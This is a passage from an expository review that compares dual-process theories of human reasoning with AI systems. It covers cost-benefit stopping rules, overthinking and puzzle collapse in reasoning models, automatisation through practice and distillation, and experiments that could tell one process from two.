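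The model also lacks an independent way to measure the strengths, so a psychologist can explain any behaviour afterwards by choosing suitable numbers. And it doesn't determine whether the threshold should be 0.7 or 0.4.

### When another step is worth its cost

Resource-rational analysis can give a reason for stopping at one point and not another. It treats human thinking as the best possible use of limited time and brainpower. On the traditional account, a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected value. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, adds a choice of computation. A resource-rational person picks the computation c that maximizes

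(expected value of the best action, judged by the estimates that c yields) − cost(c)

so a rough calculation can be a better choice than an exact one that takes longer.

Wang, in the study that reanalysed the grid puzzles, writes out the rule for a single further step, following work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald:

value of another step = E[V(s after the step) − V(s now)] − κ

Here s is the thinker's current state of knowledge, V(s) is the expected value of stopping then and giving the best available answer, E is the average over the step's possible outcomes, and κ is the penalty for taking the step. The thinker should continue while the result is positive.

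Suppose a correct exam answer earns 10 points, and each minute spent on it loses the student half a point elsewhere. The student has a 50 percent chance of being right at once, 70 percent after one minute, 80 percent after two and 84 percent after three. The first minute adds 2 expected points, the second adds 1 and the third adds 0.4, so the student should stop after two minutes.

The cost-benefit rule differs from De Neys's model when thinking is unlikely to help. In his model, people deliberate for as long as they remain uncertain. Under the cost-benefit rule, an uncertain person should stop immediately if they have no way to find the answer, as when asked for the capital of a country they have never heard of. People do seem to judge whether thinking will help. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a model of memory in which the feeling of knowing, the sense that a forgotten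 name is still in memory, helps people give up hopeless searches early and persist with promising ones.

Looking only one step ahead can mislead, though. In long division, working out the first digit barely improves the chance of a correct answer if the person then stops, so someone who valued each step separately might never begin. To avoid this, they would have to estimate the value of whole sequences of steps, which is itself a hard problem.

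### When two modes are the best design

Working out exactly how much to think can take more effort than solving the original problem. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, suggest that people avoid this by choosing between a few ready-made modes that do different amounts of computation. They calculated how many modes an ideally designed mind would have, both for a single choice between two options and for planning a series of actions under uncertainty. The best number depended on how much the problems varied and how much effort it took to choose a mode.

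An invented example shows why both matter. A person meets three kinds of problem equally often, which need 2, 20 and 24 seconds of thought. A mode of thinking always runs for its full length, and the person wants to solve every problem. Each mode beyond the first adds to the time it takes to choose one.

| Modes available | Average thinking time | Total if each extra mode adds 2 seconds | Total if each extra mode adds 10 seconds |
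|---|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 and 24 seconds | 16.7 | 18.7 | 26.7 |
| 2, 20 and 24 seconds | 15.3 | 19.3 | 35.3 |

If choosing a mode took no time or effort, three modes would be best. If it took a little, two would be best, because the 20-second mode adds little to what the 24-second mode already provides. If it took a lot, a person would do better to use one mode for every problem. One mode would also be enough if all the problems needed about the same amount of thought.

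In *A rational reinterpretation of dual process theories* (2021), Milli, Lieder and Griffiths report a plausible range of conditions under which the best design has a fast mode that does not deliberate at all and a slower, more accurate one. This gives a reason why a mind might have the two modes that psychologists describe, but it does not show that people's minds are built this way. The result is also consistent with the single-process view, because the modes differ in how much they compute, and one mechanism with two settings could produce both.

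A person still has to choose between fast and slow thinking, but the choice can take little effort if they learn from experience. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* describes an earlier model by Lieder and Griffiths in which people learn to predict which way of thinking suits each type of problem. For example, a student might learn to estimate in a multiple-choice test and to calculate in an engineering exam.

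### Effort settings, routers and trained stopping

Developers of AI systems have to solve the same problem, and some leave it to the user. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could answer at once or write a chain of thought first, and programmers could limit the number of reasoning tokens. That April, Google gave programmers a similar "thinking budget" for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could set to zero. With a setting like this, a person rather than the model guesses how hard the question is. The guess may not have much effect, since the effort levels of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models barely changed how much the models wrote when Hu and Wang tested them.

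When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router, a program that chose which model would answer each question. The choice depended on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools such as web search, and requests like "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals that included how often users switched models themselves. This arrangement resembles both the metacognitive agent in the SOFAI design and the model in which people learn which way of thinking suits which type of problem.

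Such a router is less like De Neys's switch. It judges the question before either model has answered, so it cannot detect a conflict between two answers. A conflict item should therefore be an awkward case for it. The bat-and-ball problem is short and looks like primary-school arithmetic, and a router that judges by appearances would send it to the fast model. (By 2025 a fast model would probably have solved it anyway.)

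A reasoning model can also set the length itself. It stops when it produces the marker that ends its reasoning, and training affects when that marker becomes probable. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reasoning of its R1-Zero model grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning, although nobody had set a target length. The scoring program rewarded correct answers and the right format but did not penalize extra tokens, so κ in the cost-benefit rule was zero. Such training favors continuing as long as another paragraph has any chance of improving the answer, and it does not reward stopping early on an easy question.

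Spoerer's image classifiers and Geiping's looped language model come closest to De Neys's model, because in both, the state of the computation can determine whether it continues.

### Overthinking very easy questions

If reasoning models judged difficulty as people do, they would answer trivial questions almost at once. Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) by giving 28 models 422 questions in English and Chinese. The questions covered simple reasoning, common knowledge, classifying or analysing short texts, and instructions such as giving a three-letter English word. To make sure the questions were easy, they kept only those that four small models without long reasoning had answered correctly 30 times out of 30.

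The reasoning models wrote 578 tokens on average, nearly 14 times as many as the four small models. OpenAI's o4-mini used 130 and DeepSeek-R1 used 646. Most of the larger models got more than 99 percent right, but some small ones did worse than models that answered directly, and the weakest got about 80 percent right.

The four small models had an advantage because the researchers had chosen questions that those models could answer. The Qwen3 models make a fairer comparison, since users can turn their reasoning off. The version with 32 billion weights used 103 tokens per question with reasoning off and 669 with it on. It was right practically every time in both cases, so the extra text did not make it noticeably more accurate.

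The excess was largest for instructions. In English, the small models used 8 tokens on these and the reasoning models used 673. Zhang and colleagues found that when many answers were acceptable, models quickly found one but kept exploring alternatives. In general, the models that wrote the most were not much slower to reach their first correct answer. They then solved the problem again more times, and the later rounds added less and less.

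Many models also identified the questions as easy, often beginning their reasoning with a remark such as "This looks like a simple problem". But 18 of 23 models wrote more on the questions they had labeled easy than they did on average. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small probe to tell very easy questions from competition mathematics, using only the internal activations of two of the models just after they had read the question. They tested the probe on 500 other mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. In the larger model, it classified 28 percent of the easiest problems as difficult and 91 percent of the hardest, with a steady rise in between. The probe may partly have picked up the length or topic of a question. Still, information about difficulty seems to be available before the model writes anything, but it has little effect on how much the model writes.

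Researchers have tried to correct this with further reinforcement learning. Some methods penalize long answers, and others teach a model to choose whether to reason at all. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods on the easy questions and on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The results below are for versions of one model with 7 billion weights.

| Further training | Easy: tokens | Easy: correct | Easy: answered without reasoning | AIME: tokens | AIME: correct | AIME: answered without reasoning |
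|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454 | 95.2% | 0% | 10,490 | 52.9% | 0% |
| ShorterBetter (penalizes length) | 163 | 97.2% | 0% | 5,288 | 53.3% | 0% |
| AdaptThink (chooses whether to reason) | 317 | 97.0% | 26.1% | 8,051 | 55.6% | 6.3% |
| AutoThink (chooses whether to reason) | 66 | 91.8% | 93.3% | 8,599 | 54.8% | 3.0% |

AutoThink switched almost as dual-process theory would predict. It skipped the reasoning on 93 percent of the easy questions and only 3 percent of the competition problems, although this lowered its score on the easy ones by a few points. AdaptThink, more oddly, skipped the reasoning on 77 percent of a set of moderately difficult mathematics problems but on only 26 percent of the very easy questions. It may have learned to recognize familiar kinds of problems instead of easy ones.

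Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods either generalize poorly or sacrifice accuracy. That fits the smallest models, with 1.5 billion weights, where ShorterBetter lowered the AIME score from 28 to 19 percent and AutoThink lowered accuracy on the easy questions from 82 to 60 percent. At 7 billion weights the accuracy losses were mostly small, and the length penalty shortened the text by about half on AIME and by nearly two-thirds on the easy questions. So overthinking looks more like a result of how developers train reasoning models than an inherent weakness of written reasoning.

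### The dispute over collapse on hard puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which described the opposite failure. They tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did better than reasoning models on the simplest puzzles but worse on moderately hard ones, and beyond a certain difficulty both failed completely. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles became harder, but on the Tower of Hanoi only up to about seven or eight discs. After that they wrote less, though they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the apparent thinking was superficial.

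According to *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025), a reanalysis by Lawsen attributed many of the failures to unsolvable puzzles and limits on answer length. The length limit does matter for large towers. Moving n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767 moves, and at five tokens a move the answer alone would take more than 160,000 tokens. But 8 discs take only 255 moves, so the length limit does not easily explain why the models started to write less there. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments with improved puzzles and found that the design flaws explained some of the collapse, but that the models still struggled as the puzzles became harder.

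*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* hypothesizes instead that the models gave up much as people do. People try harder as a task becomes more difficult, but only while success seems possible and worth the effort. In a 1966 experiment, Kahneman and Jackson Beatty measured people's pupils while they remembered strings of digits. According to the paper, the pupils widened with each extra digit up to six or seven, then narrowed when the task became too hard. The number of tokens that models wrote on the Tower of Hanoi similarly rose and then fell as the puzzle got harder. On this view, the models stopped putting effort into puzzles they were unlikely to solve, which is the right choice under the cost-benefit rule. The author does not suppose that they did so consciously, and thinks training probably produced the habit.

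The similarity of two curves is weak evidence for this. A model might also write less because it had learned to abbreviate long, repetitive lists, or because it had lost track of the puzzle and settled early on a wrong answer. People who give up also save effort for other things, whereas a model gains nothing by stopping and would learn to do so only if its training had somehow discouraged long or hopeless attempts.

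The paper proposes comparing models' token counts with measurements of people's pupils, and testing whether "rest" periods restore a model's performance as they do a tired person's. The second idea is hard to reconcile with how a language model works, because a pause doesn't change its weights. Clearing the text it has written so far might well help, but that is more like starting again than resting.

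### Long successes in people and long failures in models

A direct comparison of persistence in people and models gives little support to the idea that models give up as people do. Wang used de Varda and colleagues' released data to compare how long people and models spent on successful and failed attempts. The main test used the grid puzzles.

Averaging over all attempts is misleading because hard puzzles take longer and produce more failures, so Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones. The reasoning models showed the opposite pattern, with failed attempts about 26 percent longer than successful ones. A joint analysis of all 5,728 attempts confirmed this difference between people and models.

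Records of what people did on the grid suggest one reason. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. So some people gave up early, which lowered the average time for failed attempts, while others worked hard and still got it wrong. When Wang took the number of edits into account, the link between time and success shrank by about half. The models' failed texts had more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful texts of the same length. The models apparently kept going back and forth when a person might have quit.

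The result is less clear for other tasks. On short stories that call for judgments about physical causes, the models' failures were again about 39 percent longer than their successes, but people's successes were only about 10 percent longer than their failures, which could be chance. On problems of the form "A is greater than B, and B is greater than C", both people and models spent longer on successful attempts when Wang analysed the groups separately. The joint analysis still showed a difference between the groups, but each model had made only five to eight errors, too few to be conclusive. The evidence that models persist where people give up therefore comes mainly from the grid puzzles.

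Even there, the comparison is between groups. The data do not identify the participants, so more capable or more motivated people may both spend longer and succeed more often. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model figures compare different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. Long failures are not limited to reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, also wrote more when it got the comparison problems wrong.

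Wang explains the difference with the cost-benefit rule. A person who sees no way forward expects little from another minute and would rather spend it on something else. A model may continue because its estimate of the next step's value is still high, or because its training rewarded long texts for reasons unrelated to correctness.

A model can be right to reason at length even if many of its long attempts fail, provided the extra tokens raise its chance of success enough. Wang proposes measuring this effect by giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly chosen limits on its reasoning. If accuracy rises with the limit, the model is right to persist despite those failures. If accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing, the model is using tokens past the rule's stopping point.

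## How slow reasoning becomes fast through practice and training

A person who has solved many problems of one kind seldom needs to think long about the next. Children work out 6 × 7 by adding sevens, and a few years later they remember 42. Psychologists call this change automatisation, and any theory with two kinds of thinking has to allow for it. Developers can train a network to do something similar, giving in one pass the answers it first reached through a long computation. This works well for some tasks and badly for others. It also differs from human practice in that people learn while they act, and most networks learn in a separate phase.

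### Searching for letters

In 1977, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published two papers on how practice changes the way people search. Before each trial, a participant memorized between one and four characters. Twenty displays followed in quick succession, each showing up to four characters, and the participant had to report any memorized character that appeared. In the consistent condition, targets and distractors came from separate sets, such as digits and consonants, and never swapped roles. In the varied condition, a consonant could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

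In the varied condition, people did much worse as the number of characters grew. Schneider and Shiffrin explained this with a slow search that compares one memorized character with one displayed character at a time and stops at a match. With four of each, there are 16 pairs. A person has to check all 16 if there is no target, but only 8.5 on average if there is one. At 40 milliseconds per comparison (a round figure for illustration), the search would take 640 milliseconds without a target and 340 with one. In the consistent condition, the number of characters made almost no difference, as if people were checking all of them at once.

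Everyone has years of experience telling digits from letters, so this experiment could not show how the fast search develops. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, therefore trained four new people to look for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they found rose from just over 50 percent to about 90 percent. They said they constantly rehearsed the memorized letters for about the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped. By the end, they found about 82 percent of targets when each display lasted only 120 milliseconds. With the slow search, they would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well.

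Then the researchers swapped the two sets, so that the old distractors became the targets. The participants did worse than complete beginners and took about 2,100 trials to get back to 90 percent, compared with about 900 the first time. They knew about the swap, but the old targets apparently still drew their attention. This involuntary pull is close to what Evans and Stanovich mean by autonomy. But the experiment had only four participants, and other researchers have found the flat pattern in the consistent condition without long training, so thousands of trials may not be necessary.

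### Remembered answers

Gordon Logan (1988) proposed that practice works by filling memory with answers. Each time a person does a task, they store a record of that attempt, which he called an instance. On the next occasion the slow calculation races against all the stored instances, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. With more instances in the race, the fastest one tends to arrive earlier, though each addition helps less than the last. Under Logan's assumptions about retrieval times, the average response time after N attempts is

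T = a + b × N⁻ᶜ

where a is a minimum time, b is the time that practice can remove, and c sets how quickly it does so. If a is 400 milliseconds, b is 1,600 and c is 0.5 (invented numbers), the first attempt takes 2,000 milliseconds, the fourth 1,200, the 16th 800 and the 64th 600. Many skills improve along a curve like this one.

Logan and Stuart Klapp tested the idea in 1991 with sums made of letters, such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the alphabet, so they take longer to check A + 5 than A + 2. After enough practice the difference nearly disappears. When people who have practised with some letters get new ones, they go back to counting. Logan's theory predicts this, because a person has no stored answers for letters they have not practised. In this case people get faster by remembering the answers to particular sums, not by counting faster.

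### The Stroop network

People who see the word GREEN in red ink are slow to name the ink colour, but the ink hardly affects how quickly they read the word. John Ridley Stroop described this effect in 1935, and psychologists usually explained it by saying that reading is automatic and naming colours is controlled. In 1988 Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar challenged this explanation by teaching people to call four unfamiliar shapes by the names of colours. At first, ink colour disrupted the naming of the shapes, but the shapes did not disrupt the naming of ink colours. By the usual test, this made colour naming automatic, though the explanation had called it controlled. After 20 days of practice the pattern had reversed, and the shapes disrupted colour naming.

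Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, concluded that automaticity is a matter of degree and built a small neural network to show how this could work. The network can name the colour of an ink. It has one pathway for ink colour and one for words, and both lead to the same two responses, "red" and "green".

1. An input unit switches on for the ink (red or green) and another for the word (RED or GREEN).
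2. Each input feeds two intermediate units in its own pathway. A unit with total input x has the activation 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.5 when x is 0 and close to 0 when x is strongly negative. Every intermediate unit has a built-in input of −4, which nearly shuts it off.
3. A further unit stands for the task "name the colour". It adds 4 to the units in the ink pathway, which cancels the −4 and makes them sensitive. The units in the word pathway stay at −4.
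4. Both pathways feed the two response units.
5. At each time step, the network adds to the evidence for a response one tenth of that response unit's lead over the other, plus some random noise. It answers when the evidence reaches 1.

The researchers trained both pathways with the same learning rule, but they presented word reading ten times as often as colour naming. The connections in the word pathway therefore became stronger. They ended at 2.6 in the first stage and 2.5 in the second, against 2.2 and 1.3 in the ink pathway. (Connections between units that do not match have the same strengths with a minus sign.)

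Suppose the network has to name the ink of GREEN printed in red. In the ink pathway, the unit for red receives 2.2 and the unit for green −2.2, so their activations are 0.90 and 0.10. In the word pathway, the unit for green receives −4 + 2.6 = −1.4, which gives it an activation of 0.20, and the unit for red is almost at 0. The response "red" gains 1.3 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.04 from the ink and loses about 0.49 to the word, which is 2.5 times the difference between the word units' activations. "Red" is still the stronger response, but by less than it would be without the word. The same arithmetic gives the approximate number of steps to a response in each condition, leaving out the noise and the time that activations take to build up.

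| Task | Ink and word agree | Only one is present | Ink and word conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink colour | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| Read the word | 12 | 13 | 13 |

In Cohen and colleagues' network, as in people, a conflicting word makes colour naming much slower, an agreeing word speeds it up a little, and ink colour barely affects reading. Reading looks automatic and colour naming looks controlled, although the two pathways work in the same way and differ only in strength. More practice at naming colours would gradually shift the balance between them. Cohen and colleagues argue that neither speed nor interference can distinguish automatic from controlled processes, though they do not reject the distinction itself.

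However, something outside the network has to switch on the unit for the current task, and Cohen and colleagues assume that another part of the mind does this. Psychologists who believe in two kinds of thinking can argue that deliberation happens there. A later textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, attributes the job to the prefrontal cortex, which has to support colour naming because reading is so much better practised. The network weakens the case for a sharp line between automatic and effortful tasks, but it leaves open whether choosing a task is a different kind of process from performing one.

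### A network that learns from search

Chess players improve their intuition by analysing positions at length, and better intuition then shows them which lines are worth analysing. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned this loop into a training method called expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. The method pairs a fast network, the apprentice, with a slow search program, the expert. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions. The expert analyses each position by simulating 10,000 games, and the apprentice trains to predict the result in one pass. The retrained apprentice then guides the expert's next searches.

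The researchers trained networks on the expert's analysis in two ways. Some learned from the move that the search chose, and others from the share of the 10,000 simulations that the search spent on each move. Both kinds predicted the expert's move about equally well, but those trained on the shares played better. The shares also show when two moves are almost equally good, so these networks learned which mistakes matter.

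After further training, the apprentice played about as well as the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games, even though it simulated no games. It also made the search much stronger. A search guided by the apprentice won 97 percent of its games against the same search without guidance, while doubling the number of simulations won only 56 percent. As the cycle continued, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. The final program, with its search, won about 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. The board was small and a stronger version of MoHex existed, so this does not show that the final program was the best Hex player.

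DeepMind developed the same idea independently for AlphaGo Zero, with about 100,000 times as much computation. Its successor AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, worked in the same way, according to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019). The transfer from search to network was incomplete, since AlphaGo Zero's network remained far weaker alone than with search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess program that searches very deeply. The network played online speed chess at about grandmaster level without any search. A network can therefore learn to find in a single pass much of what a search finds. This may be how Leela, which was trained by AlphaZero's method, acquired the look-ahead that researchers found inside it.

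### Answering without the written steps

A language model can fill both roles in a similar transfer. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model answer questions by slow methods, which write intermediate text before the answer. They kept an answer if the model gave it in most of its repeated attempts, or if it stayed the same when they rearranged the question. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the model to give the answer directly. In the slow method used for the tasks below, the model rewrote the question in more detail and then answered the new version.

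| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Saying whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

The method also worked for ignoring biased opinions in a question and for judging which of two answers is better. Judging by the slow method took five to six times as much computation as judging directly. After training, the model needed only four tokens per judgment and agreed with people more often than the slow method did.

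The 98 percent score is suspiciously high, since the slow method that supplied the training answers was right less than half of the time. Filtering those answers explains part of it, because the score was 87.5 percent without the filter. But training the model on its own filtered direct answers, with no slow reasoning, still raised the score from 30.0 to 69.5 percent. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from practice at the task rather than from the slow reasoning. The coin problem is better evidence of transfer, because training on direct answers worked poorly there.

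The model trained on answers without the working still did badly on school mathematics problems, and only about 57 percent of those training answers were correct. A problem with several steps may also need more computation than one pass can fit in. In the same year Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber showed that some of the difficulty lies in the training method. They started from a model that wrote out its steps and removed the steps a few at a time, training the model further after each cut. A small GPT-2 model trained this way multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy, while ordinary training failed beyond four digits. A larger model solved more than half of a set of school mathematics problems without writing any steps, though Yu and colleagues note that this approach still falls short of written reasoning.

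Logan's theory cannot describe what the multiplying network learned. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the network cannot have stored the answers. Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned to multiply shorter numbers by the same method. They found that it computes products of single digits, keeps them at certain positions in the text and retrieves them when it needs them. The network still carries out intermediate steps, but inside the forward pass instead of in writing. A person who knows 6 × 7 by heart no longer carries out any steps, so people and networks can become faster for quite different reasons.

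*Boost, Disentangle, and Customize* (2025) proposes a similar transfer for writing computer programs. Other researchers have tried a compromise, in which the model reasons in lists of numbers instead of words and skips layers or steps that matter little. Most developers have moved in the opposite direction and trained models to reason at greater length, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in their survey *From System 1 to System 2*. Even distilled models, which learn to imitate a reasoning model's texts, still reason slowly.

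### Finding tumours

Saeed, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking*, built a system whose slow part trains its fast part while the system handles new cases. The fast part outlines an object in an image, such as a tumour in a scan, and a second fast network scores how plausible the outline looks. In the slow part, two networks compete to improve the outline. The system applies the better-scoring change and repeats the contest until the score stops rising. It then uses the finished outline as a training example for the fast part.

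With only 8 to 16 labelled scans per type of cancer, the slow part outperformed earlier systems on tumours of the prostate, liver, pancreas and colon and matched the best of them on kidney tumours. As the system finished more cases, its first outlines improved, so the slow part needed less time to reach the same quality. The time never fell to zero, and Saeed and colleagues suggest that tumours may vary too much for that.

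The arrangement also has a weakness that human experts share. The fast part supplies the scores that guide the slow part, so if a wrong outline scores well, the system can refine that outline and then learn from the error. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that a change can raise the score without improving the outline. They call the dual-process terms a high-level analogy and do not present the system as a model of the mind.

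### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

The comparisons so far match fast and slow thinking with short and long computation. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) matches them with two ways of learning. In-context learning is picking up a pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights, as when a network continues "strawberry → red, banana → yellow, plum →" with "purple". In-weight learning is ordinary training, which changes the weights. The paper compares in-context learning with the way people infer a rule and hold it in working memory, and in-weight learning with gradual learning by trial and error.

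The experiments use a difference in how people learn categories. If a simple rule separates two categories, such as short lines against long ones, people learn better when they see all the examples of one category before any of the other. If the boundary depends on length and angle together, so that no simple rule works, people learn better when the examples are mixed. Psychologists have taken this as evidence for two learning systems.

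A network that Russin and colleagues trained from scratch always did better with mixed examples. When it saw one category at a time, learning the second overwrote what it had learned about the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers then trained a network on 12,000 different category problems, which taught it to infer a rule from examples in its prompt. Like people, this network did better on new problems with a simple rule when the examples came in blocks, one category at a time, and better on problems without a simple rule when the examples were mixed. In the second case, learning from the prompt failed, and the resulting errors changed the weights.

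Blocks helped partly because the 12,000 practice problems had also presented their examples in blocks. To check whether blocks could help without such practice, the researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had learned from ordinary text. The task, taken from a study of people, was to learn where coloured animals belong on a grid, where colour determines one coordinate and the animal the other. After learning 9 of the 25 combinations, 47 of the 58 people who saw the examples in blocks could place the rest, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw them mixed. Both language models also worked out the remaining positions, and both did better with blocks.

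Learning in context also leads to weaker retention. When Russin and colleagues hid some of the prompt from the network, it made more errors and learned more slowly, but it remembered more once the prompt was gone, because the errors had changed its weights. People who learn under a heavy memory load likewise learn more slowly and retain more.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, compared learning a rule with memorizing answers in 530 people and in small transformers. Participants saw a ring of images and numbers and had to give the number that belonged to a central image. They could use a rule, which was to find the same image in the ring and move three places clockwise, or memorize the number for each image. People who trained on equally frequent images applied the rule to new images 86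 percent of the time but had memorized almost nothing. When a few images made up nearly all of the training, people recalled 97 percent of the numbers but did badly on new images. The transformers switched between the strategies at about the same point as people, and both groups could learn both strategies from a mixture of varied and repeated images.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People learned the rule better if the varied images came first, and they could still memorize the repeated ones later. The transformers lost the first strategy as they learned the second, regardless of which strategy came first.

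This comparison between people and networks conflicts with the one that treats a single pass as intuition. A network can learn from its prompt within a single pass, so the same computation counts as intuitive under one comparison and deliberate under the other. The deliberate kind of learning is also the faster one, since it needs a few examples while the intuitive kind needs thousands. The two comparisons are compatible if one describes how a network answers and the other how it learns, but a researcher who says that a network "uses System 1" has to specify which one they mean.

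### Practising while acting

The transfer from slow to fast reasoning is good evidence that neural networks have a functional counterpart to fast and slow thinking in people, particularly in expert iteration. In that method, the slow process finds better answers, the fast process learns to produce them, and its first guesses then make the slow process more efficient. People who study a game seem to benefit in the same way. The transfer also suggests that if some problems can be solved only by slow reasoning, this depends on training, because a network can learn to answer in one pass a question it could once answer only by writing out steps.

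The comparison is less well supported on how the change happens. In Russin and colleagues' network, the weights change little when learning from the prompt succeeds, because few errors remain to correct. A network like this would be slow to automatise a task it already does well by reasoning. People who check A + 2 = C by counting are nearly always right from the start, yet they stop counting after enough practice. Logan's theory explains this by proposing that every attempt leaves a memory, whether or not it was correct. Yu and colleagues avoided the shortage of errors by removing the reasoning steps during training, which exposed the errors in the model's direct answers.

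People also get faster with practice without anyone arranging it. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants kept searching for letters, and their rehearsal faded. A language model's weights stay fixed during use, so if it writes the same long solution in a thousand separate conversations, it will write about as much the next time unless its developers collect the answers and train it again. The developers must also choose which tasks to transfer and which answers to trust. Saeed and colleagues' system comes closer to human practice because its solved cases feed back into training. Yu and colleagues expect that future systems that learn continually will do the same and use slow reasoning only for tasks they cannot yet do well.

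## Experiments that could tell two processes from one

A network might have two kinds of processing, or one kind that runs for different lengths of time. Training can compress a long computation into a single pass in either case, and much of the evidence about errors, layers and chains of thought fits both descriptions. Some of it also fits a network that has only learned which answers people tend to write. Researchers need experiments for which these explanations predict different results.

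### Three explanations of the same answers

A model might answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem when it must reply at once, and 5 cents after a chain of thought. It might have two processes, one that produces the tempting answer and another that checks it. It might have one process that varies in degree, so that each extra layer or token does a little more of the same work until 5 cents becomes more likely than 10. Or it might only imitate people, giving the wrong answer because it often appears in quick replies and the textbook correction because it often follows an explanation. In that case the written steps would contribute nothing to the answer.

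The third explanation concerns how the model produces its answer, not where it learned to do so. Every language model learns from human text, and it could learn an effective checking method that way.

### Why a difference between conditions is not enough

Psychologists usually argue for two processes by showing that some treatment affects performance on one kind of problem but not another. In De Neys's *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), people judged arguments while a second task occupied their working memory. The second task made them worse at judging arguments in which belief and logic conflicted, but not those in which belief pointed to the right verdict. The natural conclusion is that the second task prevented deliberation, which only the conflicting arguments required.

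A treatment that affects every problem equally can look selective. For example, a chain of thought might multiply a single-process network's odds of a correct answer by eight on every problem. If the network answers 80 percent of control items correctly without the chain, the chain raises its odds from 4:1 to 32:1, or 97 percent. If it answers 20 percent of conflict items correctly without the chain, its odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, or 67 percent. The chain improves accuracy by 47 percentage points on conflict items but only 17 on control items, because the control items had little room to improve.

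Neuropsychologists have looked for stronger evidence in double dissociations, where one patient has lost ability A but kept B and another has lost B but kept A. A being harder than B would explain the first patient but not the second. For example, some people with brain damage read concrete words such as "chair" better than abstract ones such as "truth", and a few show the reverse. These opposite patterns seemed to require separate parts of the mind for the two kinds of word.

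Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words in a neural network that used the same units for all words. The network settled on a word's meaning over several rounds. Damage to the connections that brought in the spelling mostly hurt abstract words, and damage to the connections that helped the meaning settle mostly hurt concrete ones. Even damage at a single site could cause either deficit, depending on which connections it happened to destroy. *Commentary on Thomas* describes similar models of past tenses, in which a single integrated network handles both regular verbs ("walked") and exceptions ("went").

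Plaut's network had two sets of connections with different functions, so the damage revealed something real about its structure, though not a division between abstract and concrete words. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations cannot be a general method for discovering modules. He adds that even a single dissociation can be informative if no model in a whole class can reproduce it. A researcher therefore has to work out in advance what a one-process network could not do.

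### Plotting one score against another

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber proposed in 1979, can do this using only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Suppose researchers give two networks four types of problem, with and without a chain of thought. The figures are invented, and network A is the one-process network from the earlier example.

| Type of problem | Correct at once, both networks | Network A after reasoning | Network B after reasoning |
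|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sums | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| Obscure facts | 80% | 97% | 84% |
| Puzzles with a mildly tempting error | 50% | 89% | 92% |
| Puzzles with a strongly tempting error | 20% | 67% | 95% |

Each type of problem becomes a point on a graph, with accuracy when answering at once on the horizontal axis and accuracy after reasoning on the vertical axis. If one hidden quantity, such as how strongly the network favours the right answer, determines both scores, and both rise with it, the points must lie on a single rising curve of any shape. Network A passes this test, because the four types rank in the same order in both columns.

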